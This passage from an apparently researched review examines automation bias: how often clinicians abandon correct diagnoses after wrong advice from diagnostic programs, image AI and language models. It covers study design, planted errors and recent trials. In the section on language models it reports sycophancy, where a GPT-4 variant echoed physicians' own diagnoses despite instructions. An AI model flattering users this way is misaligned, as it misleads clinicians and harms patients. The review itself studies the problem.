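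The choice of measure can decide whether an intervention seems to work. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), Lambe, Hevey and Kelly gave 186 students four vignettes from the collection that Friedman's group had compiled. One group wrote down only a first impression, which was right 47% of the time. The others also had to list alternatives and weigh the evidence for each. Their final diagnoses were right 41% to 42% of the time, but the correct diagnosis was among those they had considered in 70% to 72% of cases. Reflection therefore seems very helpful if considering the correct diagnosis is enough, but not if only the final diagnosis counts. Lambe and colleagues point out that the higher figure is unsurprising, because a student with several guesses has more chances to be right. The same is true of clinicians who lengthen their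 lists after seeing a program's suggestions.

A correct diagnosis is also easier to lose when the list is short. Chanda's physicians could choose only one option, so anyone who accepted a wrong suggestion had to give up the right answer. Goh and colleagues allowed three candidate conditions, so a physician with a full list had to delete one to add another. Isabel's users had an open list, which may be why Ramnarayan and colleagues recorded no negative consultations. But Berner and colleagues let residents list up to 20 diagnoses, and the residents still dropped the correct one in 21 of 272 cases, so lack of space is not the only reason for losses.

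Some researchers replace the yes-or-no count with a graded score. McDuff and colleagues used a five-point scale on which a list scores lowest if it contains nothing related to the correct diagnosis, highest if it includes that diagnosis, and in between for a near miss. A clinician who replaces an unrelated guess with a near miss scores higher, though neither answer would count as correct. But a list gets full marks wherever the correct diagnosis appears, so moving it from first place to tenth does not change the score. Isabel's quality score, which penalised padding, could fall even when a participant had added the correct diagnosis. An average of such scores does not show how many diagnoses were corrected and how many were lost, so it is best reported alongside those counts.

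Neither the counts nor most of the scores reflect how serious each diagnosis is. In the invented endocarditis case, the patient could die if the diagnosis is lost, since the infection is usually fatal without treatment, yet losing a diagnosis of a common cold would count the same. Ramnarayan and colleagues partly addressed this by counting unsafe omissions, but they weighted them all equally.

Chanda and colleagues go further and call abandoning a correct answer the more dangerous kind of error. But a missed case of endocarditis does the same harm whether the physician never thought of it or thought of it and then dropped it. Losses are worse on average only if the diagnoses that clinicians lose are more serious, or more treatable, than the ones they gain. Based on the counts, the harm would cancel the benefit if the average loss mattered twice as much as the average gain with QMR and Iliad,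 or almost five times as much with CORA. None of the studies reports how serious the gained and lost diagnoses were, so we can't tell whether the losses mattered that much.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Participants in every before-and-after study get a second look at the cases as well as advice. To measure the effect of the advice alone, researchers need a comparison group that reconsiders the same cases with the same time and instructions, but no suggestions. They can then subtract that group's rate of corrections from the advised group's rate, and do the same for right answers that become wrong. For example, if 20% of wrong answers become right with advice and 5% do so without it, only 15 percentage points are due to the advice.

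A few studies have measured the effect of a second look by itself. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, had 47 Canadian residents diagnose 16 cases quickly and then invited them to reconsider each one. The residents revised 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%). They corrected 16 of the 436 that had been wrong or only partly right (3.7%) and abandoned 3 of the 309 that had been right (1.0%). That 1.0% is close to the 1.3% that Chanda's physicians abandoned when CORA agreed with them, which supports the idea that those six changes were noise. The residents spent an average of only 17 seconds reconsidering each case, so these results may be close to the smallest effect a second look can have.

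More effortful reflection changed more answers. In *Think Twice* (2020), Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tested 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss board exam in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed eight difficult cases as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy, then returned to each case before giving a final answer. Their average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, with half credit for partly correct answers. Among those who returned to the case without special instructions, the average rose from 0.21 to 0.23, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

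Friedman's participants improved by 5.9 percentage points. If a second look alone improved their results by two to four points, as it did for the Swiss physicians, it would explain about a third to two-thirds of their gain. The comparison is loose. The Swiss physicians had more to fix because they gave their first answers in a hurry, but Friedman's participants spent far longer on their second look.

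Reconsidering a case can also do harm. In the study by Lambe and colleagues, the students who reflected changed 17% of their diagnoses. They corrected 30 and abandoned 40 that had been right, or roughly 10% of all their cases. If the students had been using a diagnostic program, those 40 would have been counted as negative consultations. They had to come up with alternatives, which may have led them to abandon good first impressions, and the scoring considered only their final diagnosis. Even so, without a comparison group, researchers cannot assume that advice caused every loss or every gain.

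Hiding the case text, as in the Isabel study, removes most of the problem, but participants can still reconsider the case from memory. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group and acknowledge that they cannot separate CORA's effect from the effect of reconsidering the question.

McDuff and colleagues used a demanding control. Twenty internists first listed up to ten diagnoses unaided, then redid the list using either internet search and other standard resources or those resources plus the language model. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 36.1% of cases unaided, 44.4% with search and 51.7% with the model. A before-and-after comparison would attribute almost 16 percentage points to the model, but its advantage over search was about 7. This control measures what the model adds to the resources physicians already use, while a second look with no resources measures the whole effect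 of getting help.

The British trial reported in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* included a control group of doctors who had no support. Doctors who saw suggestions after giving a first diagnosis were not reliably more accurate than the control group, as their odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.10 times as high (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.37). Without a control group, a study could have reported any improvement on the advised doctors' first answers as a benefit of the suggestions.

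### Why the results are hard to combine

Goddard's review narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies of automation bias, about half of them from aviation and other fields outside healthcare. Only four of the 74, all similar in design, gave rates of negative consultations. The rates were 6% of cases in Friedman's study, 7% in a 2005 study by Westbrook, 8% in the study by Berner and colleagues, and 11% in a 2006 study by McKibbon.

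These similar rates are shares of all cases, and the proportion of answers that were correct at first differed between studies. In Westbrook's study, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards. If 7% of all answers changed from right to wrong, clinicians lost about a quarter of their initially correct answers. The corresponding figure for Friedman's participants is 15.3%. The two studies therefore differ considerably in how often participants kept a correct answer, even though their rates of negative consultations are almost the same. The type of help also differed. McKibbon's physicians, for instance, looked up answers in electronic resources of their own choosing rather than receiving a list of suggested diagnoses.

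Goddard considered negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias but did not pool them, because most of the studies reported them only in passing and had no control for the effect. Goddard also pointed out that the obvious alternative, counting how often people are wrong after wrong advice, includes people who would have given the same wrong answer without the advice.

A comparison group without advice avoids that flaw, and Goddard could combine four healthcare studies that had one. Three tested physicians reading electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's incorrect interpretation. The fourth tested whether nurses could spot errors in medication orders. People who had the erroneous computer output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. In the pooled estimate,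 erroneous advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 44%. Most of the wrong decisions in the advised group would probably have occurred without the advice. But people without advice were right in only 58% of cases, so the extra 12 percentage points of errors mean that wrong advice spoiled roughly one in five decisions that would otherwise have been correct.

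Researchers still have not agreed on a common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most published since 2023, on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. They found that the experiments measured this in different ways and called for a shared set of measures so that results could be compared. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so even with shared measures there would be very little data on clinicians to combine.

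## How often do clinicians follow a deliberately wrong AI reading of an image?

Clinicians shown a wrong AI reading of an image have erred on anywhere from almost none to well over half of the cases they would otherwise have got right. The best-known figures come from a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The two percentages describe different mammograms, and the researchers did not collect unaided ratings, so the 60-point gap probably overstates the harm. Wrong advice did much less harm in the image studies that recorded clinicians' unaided answers just before showing them the advice.

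### How researchers build a false adviser

Planted errors are easier to study with images than with written cases. A biopsy, later scans or the agreement of several experts can establish the correct diagnosis, and clinicians read images quickly, so each can work through many. Friedman's participants spent about 8 minutes on a written case before turning to the program. Radiologists in one mammogram study took 1.3 minutes per case, and clinicians in a study of skin lesions took less than 6 seconds. The advice on an image can also be a single category or score, which researchers can simply change, whereas for a written case they may have to write a whole false argument.

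The mammogram studies use BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, 3 is borderline, and 4 and 5 indicate increasing suspicion of cancer. Doctors use the category to decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis.

The simplest way to plant an error is to invent all of the AI's output. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) did this in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, in which 92 radiologists rated both breasts on each of 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 suggestions (27%) were wrong. The researchers wanted enough errors to study but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. For the same reason, six of the errors were off by one category and the other two were off by two categories. Half of the errors were too high and half were too low.

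The radiologists also had to believe in the AI, so the researchers told them it was real and had a senior radiologist draw its heatmaps, the coloured overlays that supposedly showed where it had found signs of disease. Experiments can also build trust by having the adviser give correct answers for a while before it errs, as the 2023 experiment did.

Some researchers start from a working system instead. They can alter its output or choose images so that each participant sees a fixed number of the system's own mistakes. Strictly speaking, those mistakes are not planted, but they are more realistic than planted ones.

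### The mammogram experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The mock software had screens for loading a mammogram, evaluating it and displaying a heatmap, as shown in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* by RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

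Radiologists in the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of 5 months, compared with 13 months in the moderately experienced group and almost 11 years in the very experienced group, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
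|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each row compares the same radiologists on two sets of mammograms. They rated every image with the AI's help, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no unaided readings for comparison. As in the Pakistani trial, the gap therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones.

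The figures put an upper limit on the harm if the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and right suggestions made nobody worse. Under those assumptions, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated at most 79.7% of the mammograms correctly without help, so wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by at most 60 percentage points, or three-quarters of their right answers. For the very experienced group, the limit is 37 points, or 45% of their right answers. The real losses were probably smaller, since right suggestions presumably helped.

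A similar gap can appear when the advice has a much smaller effect. After seeing CORA's answer, the physicians in Chanda's dermatology study were right 89.6% of the time when CORA was right and 33.7% when it was wrong, a gap of 55.9 points. But 21.3 of those points existed before the physicians saw the advice, because they also found the questions CORA got wrong harder. Right advice raised their accuracy by 16.1 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 18.5. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so difficulty may have contributed less to the gap.

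All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Experience seems to have helped them reject bad advice, although only five radiologists were in the very experienced group. The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions had been wrong, so they apparently missed many of the errors.

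Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found a similar gap with more radiologists. Ratings were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, about 65% of ratings erred in the same direction and about 6% in the opposite direction. This difference is hard to explain unless the suggestions influenced the radiologists.

This study also gives a rough idea of unaided accuracy, because radiologists had to click a button to see each suggestion. They did not click for about one mammogram in six, and they rated 61% of those correctly. If their unaided accuracy had been 61% on all the images, right suggestions would have raised it by 17 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 33, a loss of just over half their correct answers. But 61% may be too high for the other images, because radiologists chose when to look and often skipped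 the suggestion when an image was clearly normal or clearly abnormal.

Experience made no significant difference in this study, but that does not necessarily contradict the result from Dratsch and colleagues. More than half of this study's participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so there may have been too few highly practised readers to show an effect.

### When clinicians answer first

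In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), clinicians diagnosed magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI's help. They chose among seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles. The main study had 302 participants from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI displayed a probability for each diagnosis.

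In a second study with 155 participants, the researchers took some images for which the AI had favoured the correct diagnosis and rearranged its probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first. Each set of images included seven with the real probabilities (one for each diagnosis), two with altered probabilities, and eight that patients had taken of their own skin. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points with the real probabilities and lost 6.3 with the altered ones.

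That loss is a change from the participants' own earlier answers, so it measures harm much more directly than the gap in the mammogram experiment does. If the participants were right about as often as those in the main study, they lost roughly one right answer in ten. Participants at every level of experience did worse with the faulty advice.

In the main study, the least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while the experts changed 14.7%. Those who change their diagnoses most can also gain the most from a good AI. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), the accuracy of 41 clinicians on the same seven-way task rose from 69% to 80% when they used a newer model, PanDerm. The least competent gained 17% and the most competent 6%.

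In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI's real errors rather than planted ones. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. The participants were 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 students. Each was assigned three examinations of an arm or hand and had to decide whether anything was wrong. They answered unaided, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage. For one wrong answer, the AI's confidence was 99.3%.

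| | Before any AI feedback | After all AI feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right, everyone** | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| **AI wrong, everyone** | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| **AI wrong, students** | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| **AI wrong, qualified radiographers** | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

These are net changes in accuracy, not counts of individual switches. After wrong AI verdicts, accuracy fell by about 16% of its initial level for students and 6% for qualified radiographers. The published counts for the two groups don't quite add up to the combined ones, so the overall drop of 4.8 percentage points is approximate. The drop could also be due to chance, since the AI was wrong on only nine examinations.

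Another reason to think the drop is understated is that participants gave their unaided answers one image at a time, but their final answer covered a whole examination of two or more images. Someone who first saw only a view on which the fracture was hard to see could be marked wrong, then right after seeing all the views, regardless of the AI's reading. This would make the AI look more helpful when it was right and less harmful when it was wrong.

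Before seeing any feedback, participants did no better than chance on the examinations that the AI got right, and better than chance on the ones it got wrong. In Chanda's study, the AI and the physicians tended to fail on the same questions. Here, the AI and the participants tended to fail on different ones, so the AI had more opportunities both to correct wrong answers and to spoil right ones.

### Separate readings with and without AI

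Two smaller studies compared readings with and without AI and found larger losses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Some of the AI's marks pointed to harmless variations that can resemble an aneurysm. In these cases, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. With only nine readers across the three groups, one unusually cautious or trusting reader could account for much of the difference.

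In the other study, readers examined mammograms unaided and then with AI, while researchers tracked their eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers also looked less at the images of those patients, which is consistent with an error of omission.

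### A study in which physicians had little to lose

The largest recent experiment seems to show that physicians can resist wrong advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors, but they chose the images so that it was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as a heatmap or a paragraph written by a language model.

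The laypeople had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. Among those who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the prediction was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. Among those who also saw a written explanation, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1. Average accuracy improved only because each person saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones. If these gains and losses stayed the same, the benefit would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to a little over 60%.

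The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition, with no medical history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised that by 21.5 points. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an announcement from the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall" against bad advice.

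The physicians' low starting accuracy makes that conclusion doubtful. Clinicians who are right 11.5% of the time cannot lose more than 11.5 percentage points, even if they follow every wrong suggestion. About half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and each saw an average of about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those images as on the others, they gave only about 22 right answers in total that wrong advice could have made them change. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another that the AI suggested would not have affected the result.

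Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes the lead author's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. They may well do this, but these physicians rarely had the right diagnosis in mind.

To allow for the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were somewhat more likely to be "deferential", defined as never being right when the AI was wrong. This is better evidence for the value of expertise, but the definition also includes people who don't know the answer. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would get two images both wrong about 78% of the time. Deferential participants did have lower unaided accuracy, but for the same reason, we should expect that even if nobody followed the AI.

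### Why do the results differ so much?

The next table converts the results into the share of right answers that clinicians lost when the advice was wrong. It leaves out Xu's physicians because they had too few right answers to lose. Except for the upper limits for the mammogram experiment, the figures are net losses, so a few wrong answers that clinicians corrected may offset some of the right answers they abandoned.

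| Study and readers | Unaided comparison | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | None | At most 75% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | None | At most 45% |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced | Separate reading | 63% |
| Aneurysm study, very experienced | Separate reading | 0% |
| Eye-tracking study | Separate round | About 45% of detected cancers |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Answer just before the advice | About 10% |
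| Rainey and colleagues, students | Answer just before the advice | About 16% |
| Rainey and colleagues, qualified | Answer just before the advice | About 6% |

Losses were smallest where clinicians had just committed to an answer. This is plausible, because they had to change their diagnosis to follow the AI, whereas clinicians who see the suggestion first may never form an independent view. But the studies differ in many other ways, and the physicians in Chanda's study abandoned 35% of their right answers even though they had also answered first. Xu and colleagues randomized the order and found no overall difference in final accuracy, though more of the participants who saw the AI first were deferential.

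Clinicians are probably also more likely to follow a wrong reading when the error is believable. A BI-RADS category that is off by one is a mistake a colleague might make, and a harmless bulge in an artery can look like an aneurysm. Tschandl and colleagues picked the wrong diagnosis at random, so some of their suggestions may have been obviously wrong to a dermatologist. None of the studies isolates the effect of believability. In the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists' average errors were largest when the suggestion was off by two categories, so larger mistakes were not always obvious.

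The results also depend on what clinicians were allowed to answer. Most of these studies accepted only one category per image, but Xu's physicians could list three diagnoses. With the AI's help, the share of lists that included the right diagnosis rose by 43.5 percentage points, twice the rise for the first choice alone. This suggests that many physicians added the AI's diagnosis below their first choice. Clinicians who can list several diagnoses can also add a wrong suggestion without dropping a right answer.

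The scoring method can make the same behaviour look more or less harmful. Under exact BI-RADS scoring, a radiologist who moves from category 4 to 5 after a wrong suggestion has changed a correct answer to an incorrect one, even though both categories indicate suspected cancer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents, groups the categories by their implications for patient care, so this change would not count as an error. The study counts automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This excludes unrelated mistakes, but Goddard's objection still applies because some residents might have been wrong anyway.

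The direction of the AI's error may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), radiologists who saw an AI's findings on lung scans changed the nodules they had reported in 27 of 140 assessments, and in 23 of those they added nodules. This suggests that radiologists may be more likely to add a finding in response to an AI than to remove one. But in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists erred in the same direction as the AI more often when its suggestion was too low (73%) than when it was too high (58%).

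The AI's error rate alone does not explain much of the variation. Suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the later part of the mammogram experiment, where the potential losses were large, and 43% of the time in the X-ray study, where the measured losses were small. The higher error rate may have made the X-ray participants more careful, since their trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale over three examinations. But Tschandl's participants also lost few right answers, even though only two images in each of their sets had altered probabilities.

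## What happens when the advice comes from a language model?

In most of the trials published since 2024, clinicians did better with a language model than without one. In the studies that counted both improved and worsened answers, at least two answers improved for each one that got worse. But the average benefit ranges from almost nothing to 45 percentage points, and clinicians with a model usually score lower than the model does alone. When a model's wrong answer looks well supported, clinicians often abandon a correct answer to follow it.

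The models in these trials date from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### What is new about this kind of advice

QMR and Iliad ranked diseases, but a language model also writes an argument for each one. For the invented endocarditis case, it might write that a murmur, low fevers and weight loss together suggest an infected heart valve. If it got the case wrong, it could write an equally fluent explanation of why tiredness, back pain and anaemia suggest myeloma. Both explanations use findings from the vignette, so a physician could not reject the wrong one just by checking that the patient had those findings.

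The advice also depends on what the clinician types. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found that a version of GPT-4 sometimes suggested different diagnoses to physicians who had entered the same vignette. It also tended to repeat what physicians had told it. In one group, physicians entered their own answers along with the case, and the model was instructed to ignore those answers in its own analysis. In a small sample of 29 cases per group, all three of the physician's diagnoses still appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in a group where the model went first.

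Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. It makes the model more likely to repeat a clinician's wrong diagnosis instead of correcting it, but also less likely to contradict a right one.

Finally, language models are often more accurate than the clinicians they advise, at least on vignettes. Iliad was less accurate than some of the physicians who tested it in the 1990s, so they had good reason to be sceptical. It is reasonable for a physician to follow a model that is right more often than she is, even though this will sometimes lead her to a wrong diagnosis.

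### GPT-4 without special instructions

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in November and December 2023, using GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. The physicians who could use it had a median score of 76% per case, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the benefit was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

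All 22 surviving transcripts show that the physicians consulted the model, but they may not have asked it very good questions. Nine of the 25 had used the model at most once before, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts before testing GPT-4 alone. Alternatively, the physicians may have seen good suggestions and rejected them. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because the physicians did not record unaided answers before consulting the model.

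The scoring also makes the model's lead hard to interpret. Only 2 of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis, and 12 were for listing findings for and against three candidate conditions. A model that writes thorough lists can earn most of the points without being a much better diagnostician. Its score also came from three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians who worked without it ran from 2 to 30 percentage points.

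On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly correct compared with physicians without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial's result is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

### GPT-4 with a set procedure

Everett and colleagues thought a better way of working with the model might produce the missing benefit. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 US physicians the same six vignettes and scored the answers the same way. They customised GPT-4 with a long set of written instructions, without extra training. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could discuss the table with the model before giving a final answer.

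The 43 physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. The 27 who saw the analysis before answering scored 85%, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The model alone averaged 87%.

The trial had no separate group that used only conventional resources. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians, who could look things up but had not yet seen the model's analysis. The rise to 82% therefore includes whatever they gained from a second look at the case. The 85% does not include such a gain, because it comes from other physicians who were randomly assigned to have the model from the start.

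For the group that answered first, the researchers also scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, out of four points. This score rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. The rises were also larger than the falls, with a gain of two or more points in 29 cases and a loss of two points in only one. Altogether, physicians gained 102 points and lost 13.

These counts match positive and negative consultations only roughly, because the score reflects both the diagnosis and the next step. A physician could lose a point by replacing the best diagnosis with a plausible one, or by keeping the diagnosis but choosing a worse test. If the diagnosis got worse and the next step got better, the score might not change. The counts also do not show whether the model was wrong in the 12 cases that got worse.

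Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over Goh's earlier trial, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but the physicians also differed. In Everett's trial, 27 of the 70 used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 8 of the 50 in Goh's. A facilitator also showed Everett's physicians how to paste in the whole vignette, which may have mattered more than the table of agreements and disagreements. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary or the customised version could separate these effects.

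### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues, most of them at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, have run several randomised trials with physicians trained in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that 58 physicians completed between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with a language model scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources.

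After adjustment, the benefit was 27.5 percentage points, compared with 2 in Goh's trial. Training may be part of the reason, but both groups had received it, so the trial cannot show how much it contributed. The physicians also had much more room to improve, since they scored 42.6% without a model, compared with 74% for Goh's physicians.

The group's next trial was *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the one with deliberate errors in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for three of the six vignettes. It ran from June to August 2025. The 22 physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and the 22 given recommendations with the errors scored 73.3%. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

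Those averages include three vignettes on which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points lower than the other group. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

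All 44 physicians had access to advice, however, so these gaps compare flawed advice with error-free advice, not with no advice. The physicians with flawed advice may even have done better than they would have alone. They scored 73.3%, far above the 42.6% that physicians without a model scored in the group's earlier trial. The physicians were different and the vignettes may have been too, so the difference between the two scores is not a reliable estimate of the advice's effect. But the later trial gives no reason to think that a tool with errors in half its recommendations was worse than no tool.

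### When a citation seems to support the answer

Some newer systems look up sources before they answer and show them to the user. CORA, the dermatology system in the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, then passed the most relevant passages to Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. The model chose an answer and cited the passages it had used. Citations are supposed to make errors easier to catch, because the user can check the answer against the sources.

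After seeing CORA's answer, the 46 physicians from 21 countries judged whether each cited passage supported it, then decided whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose overall, but how they responded when CORA's answer differed from theirs depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption rate (CORA right, physician wrong at first)** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
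| **Retention rate (CORA wrong, physician right at first)** | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the correct one only about a third of the time. Physicians gave up 17 correct answers after wrong advice, 15 of them when a citation seemed to support that advice. When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians switched to it 77% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong, so they could barely distinguish right advice from wrong.

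It still made sense to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting passage and 66% when they did not. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. In the endocarditis example, a textbook paragraph stating that myeloma causes back pain and anaemia would be accurate and relevant, but it would not show that this patient has myeloma.

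The evidence that citations cause the problem is weak. The two retention rates are based on only 23 and 25 answers, and the confidence interval for the lower rate runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the passages, so their ratings could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Chanda and colleagues had no version of CORA without citations, and they acknowledge that an experiment would have to vary the citations and the correctness of the answer separately.

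The format limits what we can conclude from the study about diagnosis. The multiple-choice questions came from existing sets of medical exam questions, and not all of them concerned diagnosis. A physician choosing between printed options can also switch more easily than one who has worked out a diagnosis from scratch. But the researchers hid the names of the textbook and guidelines, and a tool that displayed them might be even more persuasive.

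### Newer trials

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, worked on up to ten complex cases and could list three diagnoses for each. The group without AI listed the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, and the group that saw GPT-5's suggestions did so in 57.5%.

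The physicians in the AI group also answered each case before seeing the suggestions, and only 25.4% of those first answers were right. Their accuracy rose by 32 percentage points after they saw the suggestions, but they ended only 20 points ahead of the other group. Some of the 12-point difference between the rise and the final lead may be chance. Physicians may also put less effort into their first answer when they know that help is coming. If so, before-and-after studies exaggerate the benefit of advice, even when reconsidering a case without advice would not improve accuracy.

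Physicians corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, an adoption rate of 47.8%. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The implied retention rate of almost 99% is probably too high, because the AI group gave about 69 correct answers in total before seeing any advice, so the 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right. Physicians who had not filled all three places could also add a suggestion without deleting their own diagnosis.

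A Spanish study used an unusual control that gives a better idea of how many errors wrong advice causes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient in April and May 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed each conversation. It displayed its suggestions in 140 consultations and ran without displaying them in the other 120, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

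When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the physician could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) where the physician could not. If the two sets of consultations were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the matching errors made with the suggestion visible would have happened without it. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, as its confidence interval ran from −3 to 37. The high rate of matching without the display makes sense because the assistant had only the information the physician had asked for, so if the physician never asked about a key symptom, the assistant lacked that information too.

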